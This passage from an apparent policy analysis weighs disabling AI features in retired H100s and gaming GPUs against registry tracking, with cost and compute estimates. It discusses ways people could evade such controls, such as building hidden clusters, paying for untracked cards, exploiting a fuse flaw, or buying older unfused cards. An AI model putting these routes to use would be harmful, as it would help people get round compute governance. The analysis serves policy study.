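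Gaming cards pose further problems. Many home PCs are offline for long periods, so an expired licence would stop a game for no good reason. Owners might also distrust a government-approved processor inside their computer. CNAS mentions the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a back door for officials. Aarne and Petrie consider most of their ideas for preventing malicious use poorly suited to consumer chips. Remote control of exported chips would also give the government that held the key a great deal of power over other countries' computers.

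### The case for disabling retired chips

Large AI companies replace their chips every few years, and most of the old ones still work. If these companies sold 500,000 H100s in one year and a tenth went to hidden clusters, those 50,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, over eight times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Without matrix units, they could perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a little over half of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

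The procedure would also be much easier than in a shop. The chips are already installed in servers, eight in each, and a technician could send the command to a whole building before anyone removed them. An inspector would need to visit only a few sites and could take random samples there. The owners are large companies that regulators already know, and many have strict procedures for destroying old hard drives.

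Disablement is most attractive if the alternative is to destroy the chips. A government that was unwilling to lose track of half a million H100s on the second-hand market might order companies to shred them. If the companies disabled the chips instead, they could sell them to scientific users. At $1,500 each, the sales would bring in $750 million, less $50 million for the procedure. However, there might not be enough buyers, and the price would probably fall well below $1,500 if so many disabled chips were sold at once.

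If the companies could otherwise sell the chips intact, however, disabling AI features would lose $8,100 per chip, or about $4 billion for 500,000 chips. Registering each sale at $5 would cost $2.5 million. Tracking might prevent much less harm, but the government could spend part of the difference on inspectors, and the chips would remain available for legitimate AI work. New fuses can't be added to H100s, so disabling the existing stock would depend on signed firmware or on an existing fuse that Nvidia has not described. Disabling is best suited to future chips whose makers plan for retirement from the start.

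### The case against disabling gaming cards

A disabled card that nobody tracks may be more useful to a determined buyer than a working card on a register. Someone who needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could buy 3,700 disabled RTX 5090s with no record of later transfers, or 1,800 intact ones that stay on the register. A buyer who expects tracking to work may reasonably pay twice as much for secrecy. A policy meant to make untracking safe could therefore help someone hide a cluster.

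The locks would also tend to fail together. Suppose a registry had stopped tracking 5 million RTX 5090s with disabled AI features, and someone then found a flaw in the fuse design. Their owners could recover the combined peak training speed of about 530,000 H100s. Ordinary diversion requires a smuggler to obtain more hardware, but these cards would already be in people's homes.

Millions of existing cards would remain outside the scheme. A cluster builder could avoid the restriction by buying used RTX 4090s and 5090s made before the new fuse was added, though their prices would probably rise if new cards lost their AI features. Gamers who bought new cards would still lose those features.
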